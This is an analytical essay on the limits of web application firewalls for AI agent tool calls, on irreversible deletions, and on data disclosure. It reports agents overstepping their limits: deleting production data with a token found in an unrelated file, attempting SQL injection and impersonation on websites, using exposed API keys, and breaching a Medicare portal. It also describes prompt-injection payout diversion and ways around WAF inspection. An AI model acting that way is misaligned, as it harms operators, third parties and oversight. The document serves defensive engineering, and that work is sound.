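The query matches the rule, so the WAF blocks it. The WAF would also block the call if an instruction planted in a document had led the agent to fetch the same addresses for an outsider. The command `DELETE FROM customers`, which erases every record in the table, does not match this rule, although another injection rule might catch it. The rule matches a phrase common in injections, regardless of what harm the command does or whether anybody asked for it.

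Other tools that accept free text have the same problem. An agent might send an email with the sentence "The union will select a delegate from each branch," which also matches the rule. The rule is active even at paranoia level 1.

netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a tutorial, gives an idea of how many false alarms such content can cause. Its test used Drupal, a program for managing websites. The tutorial's writer published articles about SQL injection, read them in a browser and searched for SQL statements, up to a total of 10,000 harmless requests. At paranoia level 4, without the exceptions that the project offers for Drupal, netnea counted more than 27,000 false alarms, or an average of at least 2.7 per request. With the default level and those exceptions, almost all of them disappear.

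Administrators deal with false alarms by writing exceptions, which OWASP CRS calls *rule exclusions*. An exclusion can switch off one rule or a whole category of rules, for the entire service or for a single value at a single path. With `execute_sql`, the natural choice is to switch off the SQL injection rules for the argument that contains the query. The firewall then allows both the newsletter query and the command that erases the customer table.

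Excluding firewall rules by path is less precise for MCP than for an ordinary website. A website has different paths for logging in and for writing a blog post, but a remote MCP server receives calls to all its tools at one path. If an administrator turns off the injection rules for that path, tools that should never receive SQL lose that protection too. The exclusion should therefore specify the argument and, if possible, the tool.

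If the administrator instead leaves the false alarms in place, employees learn to ignore them, and real attacks can go unnoticed. An alert also copies the matching text into the log. OWASP CRS warns that this text may contain passwords or payment card data, and with an agent it could include parts of a customer's email or a confidential report.

### The same request, with and without permission

The two payout calls in the table contain different account numbers, so a rule could in principle distinguish them, but some calls are impossible to tell apart. Suppose the merchant's owner has opened an account at a new bank, `acct_MERCHANT_002`, and plans to move the payouts there at the end of the quarter. If the agent makes the change when the owner asks for it, the call is authorized. If a supplier's email mentions the new account before then and the agent switches the payouts at once, nobody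 has authorized the call. Both calls name the same tool and account and use the same credential.

Let *x* be everything a filter receives about a request, and let *c* be the facts outside the request that help determine whether it is authorized: what the user may do, which task the user gave the agent, and where the values in the call came from. Authorization depends on both, so we write it as *A*(*x*, *c*), which is 1 if the call is authorized and 0 if it isn't. The filter's decision depends only on *x*, so we write it as *F*(*x*), where 1 means that the call passes.

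Now suppose the same request *x* can occur in two situations, *c*₁ and *c*₂, where

*A*(*x*, *c*₁) = 1 and *A*(*x*, *c*₂) = 0.

*F*(*x*) has the same value in both situations. If it is 1, the filter passes the unauthorized call in the second situation. If it is 0, the filter blocks the authorized call in the first. A longer list of signatures, a lower threshold or a machine-learning detector changes *F*, but the new *F* still depends only on *x*, so the filter still makes one of the two errors.

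If a share *q* of the calls with the same *x* are authorized, any filter will misjudge at least a share of min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of them on average. Suppose an agent requests 20 identical payout changes over a year, 19 of them authorized. Passing all of them causes one error, and blocking all of them causes 19. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the filter blocks each call with probability *r*, the expected number of errors is 19*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 18*r*, which is lowest when *r* is zero.

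However, one diverted payout may cost more than 19 delayed changes, so a merchant could reasonably have the WAF block every payout change and have a person make them on the payment company's website instead. This is capability gating enforced at the WAF, and it works as long as the merchant can do without the tool.

The argument applies only when the same request can be authorized in one case and unauthorized in another. If everyone may use a weather tool for any city at any time, a filter can allow every call to it. Often *x* contains some evidence about permission. A refund of 10,000 dollars from a shop that sells kettles is probably unauthorized, so a filter that blocks it will rarely be wrong. A WAF that stores earlier requests has a larger *x* and can detect the fiftieth refund of the day. But it still has no access to the owner's plan for the end of the quarter, because the plan is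 not in any of the requests.

A filter could distinguish the authorized payout call from the premature one by checking a signature if the request included the owner's signed approval naming the new account. Someone would first have to create that approval and decide what it covers.

The same argument applies to network firewalls. If *x* stands for the request together with the connection that carries it, any firewall rule is a rule on *x* and cannot avoid the errors described above. A firewall that decrypts the traffic can read about as much as a WAF. A firewall that cannot decrypt it makes further errors, because requests that a WAF could distinguish can look the same to it.

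### Older problems of the same kind

Web developers faced this difficulty long before agents existed. Suppose a customer signs in to an online shop and opens her invoice, number 1001. She then changes the number in the address to 1002, and the shop shows her another customer's invoice. The shop checks that she has signed in but not that she may see that invoice, a flaw called *broken object-level authorization*. The owner of invoice 1002 requests it in the same way, so nothing about the number is suspicious.

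OWASP CRS states that a fresh installation has "no awareness of the web services" behind it, and it therefore has no record of who owns which invoice. The shop's database has that record, so a programmer can fix the defect by making the shop check that the invoice belongs to the signed-in customer. A WAF can help if the attacker requests hundreds of invoices in a row, but a request for a single invoice looks like normal use.

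*Business-logic abuse* is using a service's functions as its programmers built them, but in a way that defeats their purpose. A shop gives every new customer ten dollars, and one person opens thirty accounts. A hotel lets guests cancel free of charge, and a competitor reserves every room for the summer. Each request, on its own, could come from a genuine customer. To find the pattern, the business has to compare accounts, payment details and delivery addresses, most of which are in its own records.

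An ownership check protects the invoices but, like the earlier test for broken access control, allows the diverted payout. The application behind the WAF has the information needed to catch an unauthorized invoice request. Catching the diverted payout requires the employee's message and the merchant's rules, which the merchant has but the payment company does not.

### WAFs that read MCP messages

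WAF manufacturers could object that this describes a generic filter, and that their newer products analyse tool calls specifically. The security company Fortinet has added this function to its WAF, FortiWeb. According to Fortinet's *MCP Protocol*, FortiWeb acts as a reverse proxy between an MCP client and an MCP server and examines messages in both directions.

FortiWeb searches the method, tool name and argument values in calls from the client for signs of an attack, such as SQL injection or hidden shell commands. It searches tool descriptions and prompts in messages from the server for text meant to manipulate a model. It also compares each message with the official MCP schema, which specifies the required fields and data types.

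If a planted instruction leads a model to send an injection string to a tool with a vulnerable database query, FortiWeb can block the call before it reaches the tool. Scanning tool descriptions could also expose some of the poisoned descriptions discussed earlier, which an ordinary WAF is not designed to examine. Fortinet's guide does not report how often these scans succeed. A routine-sounding request in a description for one extra piece of data may be harder to recognise as malicious than a command to ignore the model's instructions.

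None of the FortiWeb settings that the guide describes stores a user's permissions or the values a user has approved, although the guide claims that FortiWeb ensures messages are "valid, authorized, and free of malicious injection attacks". Schema validation checks the form of an MCP message, so it passes both payout calls, which have the same form.

FortiWeb's default action is "Alert", which accepts the connection and records the problem, so an administrator has to select a blocking action before FortiWeb stops anything. The guide states that FortiWeb inspects all argument values, but then specifies one named `location`, so a merchant would need to test whether FortiWeb also examines `account`. If a trusted tool causes false alarms, administrators can exempt it by name from the scan for manipulative text. If the server later changes that tool's description, FortiWeb may not scan the new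 version.

F5, another manufacturer, announced MCP protection in July 2025. Its *Securing the New AI Attack Surface* (2025) says that the company's WAFs can examine traffic to MCP servers through an integration with the MCP Remote software library. The article is promotional and doesn't explain which parts of a call the WAF checks. It lists broken access control among the problems that F5's products have guarded against for over a decade. WAFs can block some cases, such as a request from the internet to a page meant only for administrators, if a rule marks the page as restricted. Such a rule is a small piece of authorization policy.

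F5 also argues that agents need this protection because they cannot tell a helpful request from a malicious prompt. This is a good reason to put a check outside the model, but the WAF has less evidence than the model about whether the employee wanted the change. The model receives the employee's message and the outsider's email, while the WAF receives only the resulting call.

### A list of permitted accounts

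A WAF can stop the diverted payout if it has the right rule, and most products accept custom rules in addition to the standard ones. The merchant could route its agent's payment calls through its own WAF and add a rule that blocks `update_payout_account` unless the account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The rule needs no model or statistics, and it would work however persuasive the outsider's email was.

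It matters whether such a rule passes calls with an approved account or blocks calls with any other. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a WAF applies custom rules before the Core Rule Set. Once a request matches a custom rule, the WAF blocks or passes it and evaluates no further rules. If the merchant's rule passed any call with an approved account, the WAF would skip the injection rules for that call, and an injection string in another argument would get through. A rule that blocks calls with any other account avoids this, because calls with an approved account don't match the rule and go on to the remaining checks.

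With this rule, the WAF enforces authorization. It serves as a *policy enforcement point*, a component that holds a request until a policy allows or denies it. The policy came from somebody at the merchant, who determined which account was legitimate and entered it, and not from the request or the Core Rule Set. When the merchant changes banks, somebody has to give permission for the new account by editing the list.

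The payment company would find the same rule harder to maintain. Its WAF serves many merchants, so the WAF would need a list of accounts for each merchant and a way to determine which merchant a token belongs to. The company already keeps this information in its database. If it wants merchants to approve accounts in advance, checking them in its application makes more sense than copying the data into the WAF.

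Lists also work better for some tools than for others. A merchant can easily list its one or two bank accounts, but it has thousands of customers, and new ones write every day. To check a refund, the WAF would need the order, the amount paid and the warehouse's confirmation that the item has come back. An administrator could connect it to all these records, but the WAF would then be acting as an authorization gateway.

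Identical requests remain a problem even with the short list. If the owner adds `acct_MERCHANT_002` to the list in March to prepare for the move, the agent can switch the payouts early and the rule will allow the call. To prevent this, the owner would have to add the account on the day of the move, or set the rule to allow it only from that date.

### Parts of a request that the WAF does not read

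The description so far assumes that the WAF inspects the whole request. In practice, many WAFs inspect a body only up to a certain size, because they have to hold it in memory and check it against many patterns while the sender waits. If the body exceeds the limit, the WAF can refuse the request or forward it without inspecting the rest.

Suppose a WAF reads the first 8,000 bytes of a body, and a payment tool takes a `memo` and an `account` as arguments. JSON does not require the arguments to appear in a particular order. If the memo comes first and is 10,000 bytes long, the WAF does not read the account number. An attacker who can influence the memo, for example through the text of an email that the agent copies into it, could deliberately make it long enough to push the account number past the 8,000-byte limit.

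A request can also exceed the WAF's inspection limit by accident, because agents often send long arguments, such as a whole report or a program's source code. Refusing every oversized request would block much legitimate work, but passing them leaves the end of each one unchecked. If the account is in the unchecked part, a rule that blocks calls containing a wrong account will let the call through. A rule that requires an approved account to be present will refuse the call, which is safer for a payment.

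In FortiWeb, an administrator can also set a size limit of up to 4,194,304 bytes for response messages from an MCP server, or set no limit. A message that exceeds the limit violates the rule, but by default FortiWeb logs it and accepts it.

The format of the body can cause a similar gap, because a WAF chooses a parser based on the header that declares the format. According to OWASP CRS, attackers may be able to bypass the WAF completely if an administrator permits a new format without activating the right parser.

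These limits come from engineering and configuration, so a company can raise the size limit, pay for more computing power and correct the parser. Even then, the WAF would read every byte of the diverted payout and still score it 0.

### Agent misconduct that resembles an attack

Agents sometimes produce the kind of traffic that a WAF is built to stop. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes three events that affected it in October 2026. During another organisation's evaluation of AI systems, agents probed Epoch's website, attempted exploits and impersonated staff. According to Epoch, they accessed no private data.

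An attempted exploit reaches the target as a hostile request, whether a criminal or an agent sent it. A WAF in front of the target can match the request against its signatures without any information about the agent's instructions. Nobody outside a site's organisation normally has permission to run exploits against it, so an exploit in a request is strong evidence that the request is unauthorized. But a message sent falsely in an employee's name may contain only ordinary sentences, so detecting impersonation requires checking who sent it.

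The research nonprofit Transluce found comparable behaviour on government websites. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June 2026, apparently looking for school statistics to answer a benchmark question. When their requests failed, they tried SQL injection. Agents also made about 900 requests to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, including several injection attempts, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The Department of Education reported no impact, and Canadian authorities found no sign of a compromise.

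Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*, notes that researchers linked some of the agents to OpenAI, though TechRadar describes the attribution as unconfirmed. Transluce believes that whoever assigned the work probably wanted only the data and did not ask for an attack. If so, these were unauthorized calls of a kind a WAF can recognise. But that protection belonged to the targets, so the agents' operator would have needed its own check on outgoing requests to stop the calls before they reached the targets' websites.

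Transluce also recorded less conspicuous methods. According to TechRadar, one agent used a temporary email address to try to register for a Bureau of Economic Analysis API key under the name "OpenAI Research". Another tried to retrieve Census Bureau data with API keys that other people had accidentally exposed. A request with someone else's working key can have the same form as one from the key's owner, and it need not contain any text that an injection rule would match.

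## When a deletion cannot be undone

The harm from a request that gets past both kinds of firewall can sometimes be undone. Suppose the merchant's support agent deletes its ticket database. If the hosting company keeps deleted databases for two days, an employee can restore the tickets within that time. If the company erases deleted databases immediately and the merchant has no other copy, the tickets cannot be recovered.

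An effect is *irreversible* when neither the operator nor the tool's provider can restore the earlier state. Nobody can determine this from the call alone, because it also depends on the system that carries out the call. Reversibility depends on whether the old state survives anywhere, who can restore it, how long they have, and what restoring it requires.

Rebuilding deleted data is also different from restoring it. A shop that loses its order records may piece most of them together from payment receipts and customers' emails, but the new records will have gaps and errors and take days to make.

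### One command, two outcomes

Railway hosts other companies' software and databases. It stores a customer's data on a *volume*, which works like a disk, and the command `volumeDelete` removes one. Until late April 2026, Railway queued a deletion for 48 hours and emailed a link for cancelling it if the customer used the dashboard, its website for managing services, but erased the volume immediately if the deletion came through the API.

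One customer discovered the difference on 13 April, after deleting the wrong volume through the API. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, explains that two volumes were attached at the same place, which kept the database from starting. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The post mentions no AI agent, so this was probably a human mistake.

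Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in undo function. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the function covers changes the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not files it deletes, moves or copies with shell commands. The user can therefore undo the change if the agent empties a file with the editing tool, but needs another copy if the agent deletes the file from the shell.

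### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's *staging* environment (a separate copy of a system, used for testing changes). The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

As the founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token for Railway's API, looked for one, and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for the rest of the API. The agent then sent one request, which contained this:

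```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

In GraphQL, the query language that Railway's API uses, a *mutation* is a request that changes something. Without requiring confirmation, the API deleted the volume that held the *production* database, the one PocketOS's customers were using. The deletion also removed the volume's backups. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

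In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also writes that the request was authenticated and that the API handled it as it would any request from a deployment script.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab responds that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that the one used here had the widest scope available. But he concedes that Railway did not make the choice clear when users created tokens, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work needed. Apart from permissions for third-party apps, the limits he lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A narrower token might have protected production, but nothing he describes would have let Crane create one for domains only.

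A network firewall would have recorded a connection to an approved host, Railway's authentication check received a valid token, and a web application firewall would have found a well-formed request. None of them had information about the agent's task, which concerned staging and did not require a deletion.

### From reported loss to recovery

PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so when people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up during those three months were still paying through the payment company Stripe, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

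More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. TechSpot's early report, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, called the incident a "full data-loss event".

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

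The deletion could therefore be undone, but not by PocketOS alone. The technical work took half an hour, but PocketOS didn't have its data back for about two days. In the meantime, its staff rebuilt bookings by hand in an older database, which someone would later have had to reconcile with the restored data.

Crane had good reason to believe the backups were gone. He quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the API's older deletion route made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used.

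Railway told the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April that the deletion was permanent, 11 days before the same API command deleted PocketOS's volume. If Railway had a disaster backup of the earlier volume too, it might have been able to restore it. "Permanent" may have meant only that the customer could not reverse the deletion. The forum thread records no further attempt at recovery, and Railway's software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had replied. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, and a customer with a smaller audience might not get the same effort.

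### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it did it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane calls the reply a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony.

The PocketOS agent's reply after the deletion is weak evidence of why it acted, as is the apology from Summer Yue's agent after it deleted her email. The model generated the reply from a context that would by then have included an accusing question, and probably the rules and the outcome, which together make an apology likely. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

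The rule quoted in the reply prohibits destructive commands to Git, the version-control program, unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a Git command. The rule's purpose arguably covers the deletion, but a careful diagnosis would have mentioned the difference.

An investigator can still use the reply for leads. For example, it suggests that staging and production may have shared the volume, which the investigator could check against Railway's records. The request, the file that contained the token, and the text the model received before the call are better evidence than the reply.

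Crane also quotes Cursor's claim, in its documentation, that its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy production systems. It is unclear why they did not stop this one. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery, it had found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* covered the post, which the developer has since deleted.

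The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that 10 of the 11 repair jobs went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test environment, which meant clearing out the old copy.

That copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that point to another location on the computer. These led back to the live project, and the cleanup followed them and deleted the files there. It removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted.

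A runtime that checked only the folder's name might have approved the deletion, since the agent was supposed to clear the old test copy. To catch the problem, the runtime would have had to check where each junction led. Some deletion commands remove a junction without touching its target, so the same cleanup could have been harmless with different software.

The developer used Git, which stores a project's history, but had no copy on another machine. The deletion left Git's *index*, a list of the project's files, but destroyed its *object database*, which stores their contents. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not restore what was in the files.

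All of this comes from one person's account, which nobody has independently confirmed, although the figures are precise and the mechanism is plausible. Other users suggested file-recovery software and Windows's shadow copies. It is not known whether the developer tried either, so the loss may have been less final than it seemed from the post.

Firmer evidence that coding agents delete the wrong files in this general way comes from OpenAI, which investigated a handful of reports about its model GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explains, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that the model had tried to point the setting for the user's home directory to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access and run it without a sandbox.

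### A television season lost in editing

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

TV4 confirms the loss but denies that an AI agent caused it. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a spokesman first blamed a technical failure, and TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Mia Lindqvist, the programme director, later said that no "independently acting" agent was involved and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. TV4 finally reported that its investigation had found human error, "not AI".

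Several headlines were more certain than this. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* opens by stating that an AI agent deleted the work, then reports TV4's denial. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* concludes that nobody can be sure AI was to blame until the companies disclose more. Human error and an AI agent could both have been involved, since a person might have given an agent access it should not have had. But TV4 expressly ruled out AI, though it has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

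The case is therefore poor evidence about agents, but it illustrates the difference between restoring and rebuilding. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone. If neither Mastiff nor anyone else can recover the files, that edit is permanently lost, even though viewers will eventually get a season.

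### Delayed deletion

Railway has since changed its API so that `volumeDelete` marks a volume as deleted and keeps the data for 48 hours (a *soft delete*) instead of erasing it immediately. When sungkhum asked about the incident in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, staff confirmed that the API now has the same grace period as the dashboard.

The dashboard already had this protection. Abdelwahab's article on Railway's engineering shows that when a customer applies a set of changes, Railway's software starts a series of automated steps, one of which schedules any volume deletions for later. The older API command apparently bypassed these steps. Because the delay was part of one route to deletion rather than the deletion itself, a command sent by another route could avoid it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked to prevent this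 kind of gap.

Delayed deletion uses some storage and postpones deletions that people want, such as when a customer asks a company to erase personal data. It can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that Railway reported a successful deletion each time, but the volume was still there. Railway replied that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that it had emailed a restoration link. The volume was no longer attached to any service, so it did not appear in the dashboard, and the customer could not cancel the deletion there. An agent could misread the same messages and keep trying other ways to remove the volume.

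The window also covers only what the provider counts as a deletion. If an agent runs `DELETE FROM customers` inside the database, the volume still exists, so Railway does not schedule it for deletion. The same is true if the agent blanks out every customer's address. To recover from either, the merchant needs a copy from before the change.

### Snapshots and separate backups

A *snapshot* records the state of a volume or database at one moment. It is usually quick to make and restore, so a company can take one every hour and return to it after a bad query. But many providers manage snapshots through the same account as the original data, so one credential may be enough to delete both. Crane argues that PocketOS's volume backups were really snapshots, because they were in the "same blast radius" as the database. The local Git history in the 48,218-file case had the same weakness, because it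 was on the same computer as the project, where the cleanup could reach it.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes another example. Alexey Grigorev, who runs two websites on AWS, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. He asked the agent to clean up some duplicate resources, then gave it a file that described both sites. The agent ran Terraform's `destroy` command on everything in the file, which deleted a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots that Grigorev had relied on as backups. Like PocketOS, Grigorev needed his provider to recover the data, and AWS support helped restore it in about a day.

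A more independent backup is stored with another company, or at least in another account, and the credential for it is not kept on the agent's machine. Ideally, the backup program can add new copies but not change or delete old ones, so even an agent that takes over the program cannot destroy them.

A 2024 incident that did not involve AI shows why the separation matters. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. The fund had copies in more than one region, but the deletion affected those too. It recovered because it also had a backup with a third party. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway's service offline. A customer whose only backup was at Railway presumably could not have used it that day, even though nobody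 had deleted it.

Separate backups cost money for storage and transfer, and they create another copy of customers' data that somebody has to protect. They also miss recent changes. If the merchant makes a backup at two in the morning and the agent deletes the database at six in the evening, the backup will lack the last 16 hours of orders. More frequent backups reduce this loss but cost more.

A backup can also fail without anybody noticing. Mastiff apparently had a backup system, and PocketOS had a recoverable backup that was three months old. Teams can find such problems early by regularly restoring a backup and checking what comes back. Grigorev added periodic restore tests after his incident.

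### Confirmation that the agent cannot give itself

A confirmation step can prevent a deletion, whereas backups and delays help after one. Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by SMS or email.

How much protection each of these suggestions offers depends on whether the agent can answer the confirmation request itself. An agent can look up a volume's name and type it as easily as a person can. Email works only if the agent has no access to the inbox, and the merchant's support agent reads email all day. An SMS to an employee's phone is better, as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

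*Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the database-software company Prisma, explains that its tool used to ask whether the user wanted to reset the database, and typing `y` was enough to lose all the data. The tool now refuses its most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is running them, until a human explicitly consents. This safeguard works only if the tool recognises the agent. Prisma itself considers it insufficient and recommends its new version, which it says makes such actions impossible to start. Prisma is advertising that version, but the limitation it admits in the current safeguard is real.

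A confirmation step in one tool also does not stop an agent that uses another. At PocketOS, the agent bypassed Railway's dashboard and sent the request directly to the API. The service that performs the deletion has to require confirmation itself, or refuse the call for some other reason before it runs. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own MCP server, and says its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for them to "go rogue". This is capability gating, so an agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong volume.

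Requiring a person to confirm deletions also slows down legitimate work. Companies use scripts that create a test database, run their tests and delete it, many times a day. If each deletion needs confirmation by SMS, scripts running overnight stop until someone replies, and employees may start to approve requests without reading them. Limiting confirmation to production data avoids most of this, as long as the system has an accurate record of which data is in production.

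Grigorev went further and stopped letting the agent run Terraform. He now reviews every plan and performs destructive actions himself. He also switched on deletion protection, which blocks deletion of a resource until somebody removes the protection. That helps only if the agent lacks permission to remove it. The extra work is probably acceptable for a small website, but a company that wants agents to manage hundreds of databases would lose much of the benefit of using them.

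### How fast the damage happens, and how fast people respond

Many companies rely on alerts, which work only if somebody can respond in time. Let *D* be the time an agent needs to finish the damage, *R* the time until a person acts, and *W* the length of any recovery window after the deletion. The person can stop some of the damage if

*R* < *D*,

and can undo it through the recovery window if

*R* < *D* + *W*.

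At PocketOS, *D* was nine seconds. Crane notified Railway within ten minutes, but *R* was still up to about 67 times as long as *D*. Switching the agent off would not have helped by then, because Railway had already carried out the request. The API had no recovery window, so *W* was zero. With the new 48-hour window, Crane would have had almost two days left to cancel the deletion.

When an agent deletes files one after another, a fast response can save some of them. The cleanup deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, or about 470 per second. Assuming a steady rate, about 28,000 files would already have been gone if the developer had received an alert and stopped the agent after one minute, and all of them would have been gone after two.

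A person watching an agent may not be able to stop a deletion in time. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up temporary files. Claude tested whether the script would flag his home directory as too dangerous to delete, and the script did. But the test's cleanup step reused the variable that contained the directory's name, so it deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late. He later recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

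| Case | Time to do the damage | Response | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Crane notified Railway within 10 minutes | Apparently everything, after about two days |
| 48,218 files | 103 seconds, by one developer's account | The agent reported the damage afterwards | No recovery reported |
| Guillemot's home directory | Not reported | He stopped the process while it was running | Most of the data, from several sources |

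These comparisons apply only if something triggers an alert. Nothing about the PocketOS request looked abnormal, so an alert would have to cover every volume deletion, authorized or not. Railway's restoration email does this, and it generates few messages because companies rarely delete volumes. But the customer may not read the email in time. Railway had emailed a link to one customer, meirelon, who still tried five times to delete the volume before learning of the window on the forum.

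The recovery window also has to be longer than the time staff are away. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before an employee returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. A seven-day window would cover ordinary weekends and most public holidays, but the deleted data would have to be stored for longer. It would not undo the disclosure if the agent had sent the data to an outsider before deleting it.

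## Disclosures, payments, messages and changes to other people's systems

A backup does not help once an outsider has read the merchant's data, received its money or acted on a false message, because part of the damage is outside the merchant's systems. Recovery then depends on what other people can and will do, and often on how soon somebody tells them.

### Data that somebody has read

When an agent reads a file, the runtime copies the contents into the model's context and usually into a log as well. If the agent then emails the contents, more copies end up on machines the operator does not control. The original file is unchanged, so its owner may notice nothing. People can delete the copies they know about but can't be sure there are no others, and anyone who has read the data may remember it.

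In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

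OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company said the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

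Services Australia can delete the test file and repair the flaw that let the agent in. OpenAI can delete its copies of what the agent read, but the agency would have to trust that it had done so. The remaining harm is probably small, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". File names and settings are mainly useful to someone trying to break into the same portal. The responsible minister has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform, which would make most of that information useless.

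Credentials are the easiest kind of disclosed data to deal with because their owner can replace them, which isn't possible with a patient's diagnosis. If the settings had contained a password, Services Australia could have changed it, and the old one would have stopped working.

But the owner first has to learn of the disclosure. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the access. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Anyone who had obtained a password from those files could have used it throughout that time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

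A single incident can disclose both credentials, which a company can replace, and records, whose disclosure it can't undo. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had internet access by mistake, although they had been told they had none. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's systems. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

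When an agent discloses data, its operator may have a transcript of every call and result, which can show what the agent read more precisely than the logs of the system it entered. But a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

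### Money that has left the account

An employee can easily reverse a change to the merchant's payout account by setting it back to `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The next payout then goes to the right place, but this doesn't recover the payouts already sent to the attacker.

Whether the merchant can recover a payout depends on the payment network and how far the money has travelled. The payment company can cancel the payout while it still holds the money. Once the money has reached the receiving bank, recovery usually requires that bank's cooperation, and the money must still be in the account.

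In the United States, most direct deposits go through the ACH network. Its rules let the sending side reverse an erroneous payment within five banking days after it settles. The permitted reasons include a duplicate payment, a wrong amount and a wrong recipient. A diverted payout may not clearly qualify, because the payment company paid the account it had on file. Even a permitted reversal can fail if the attacker has emptied the account.

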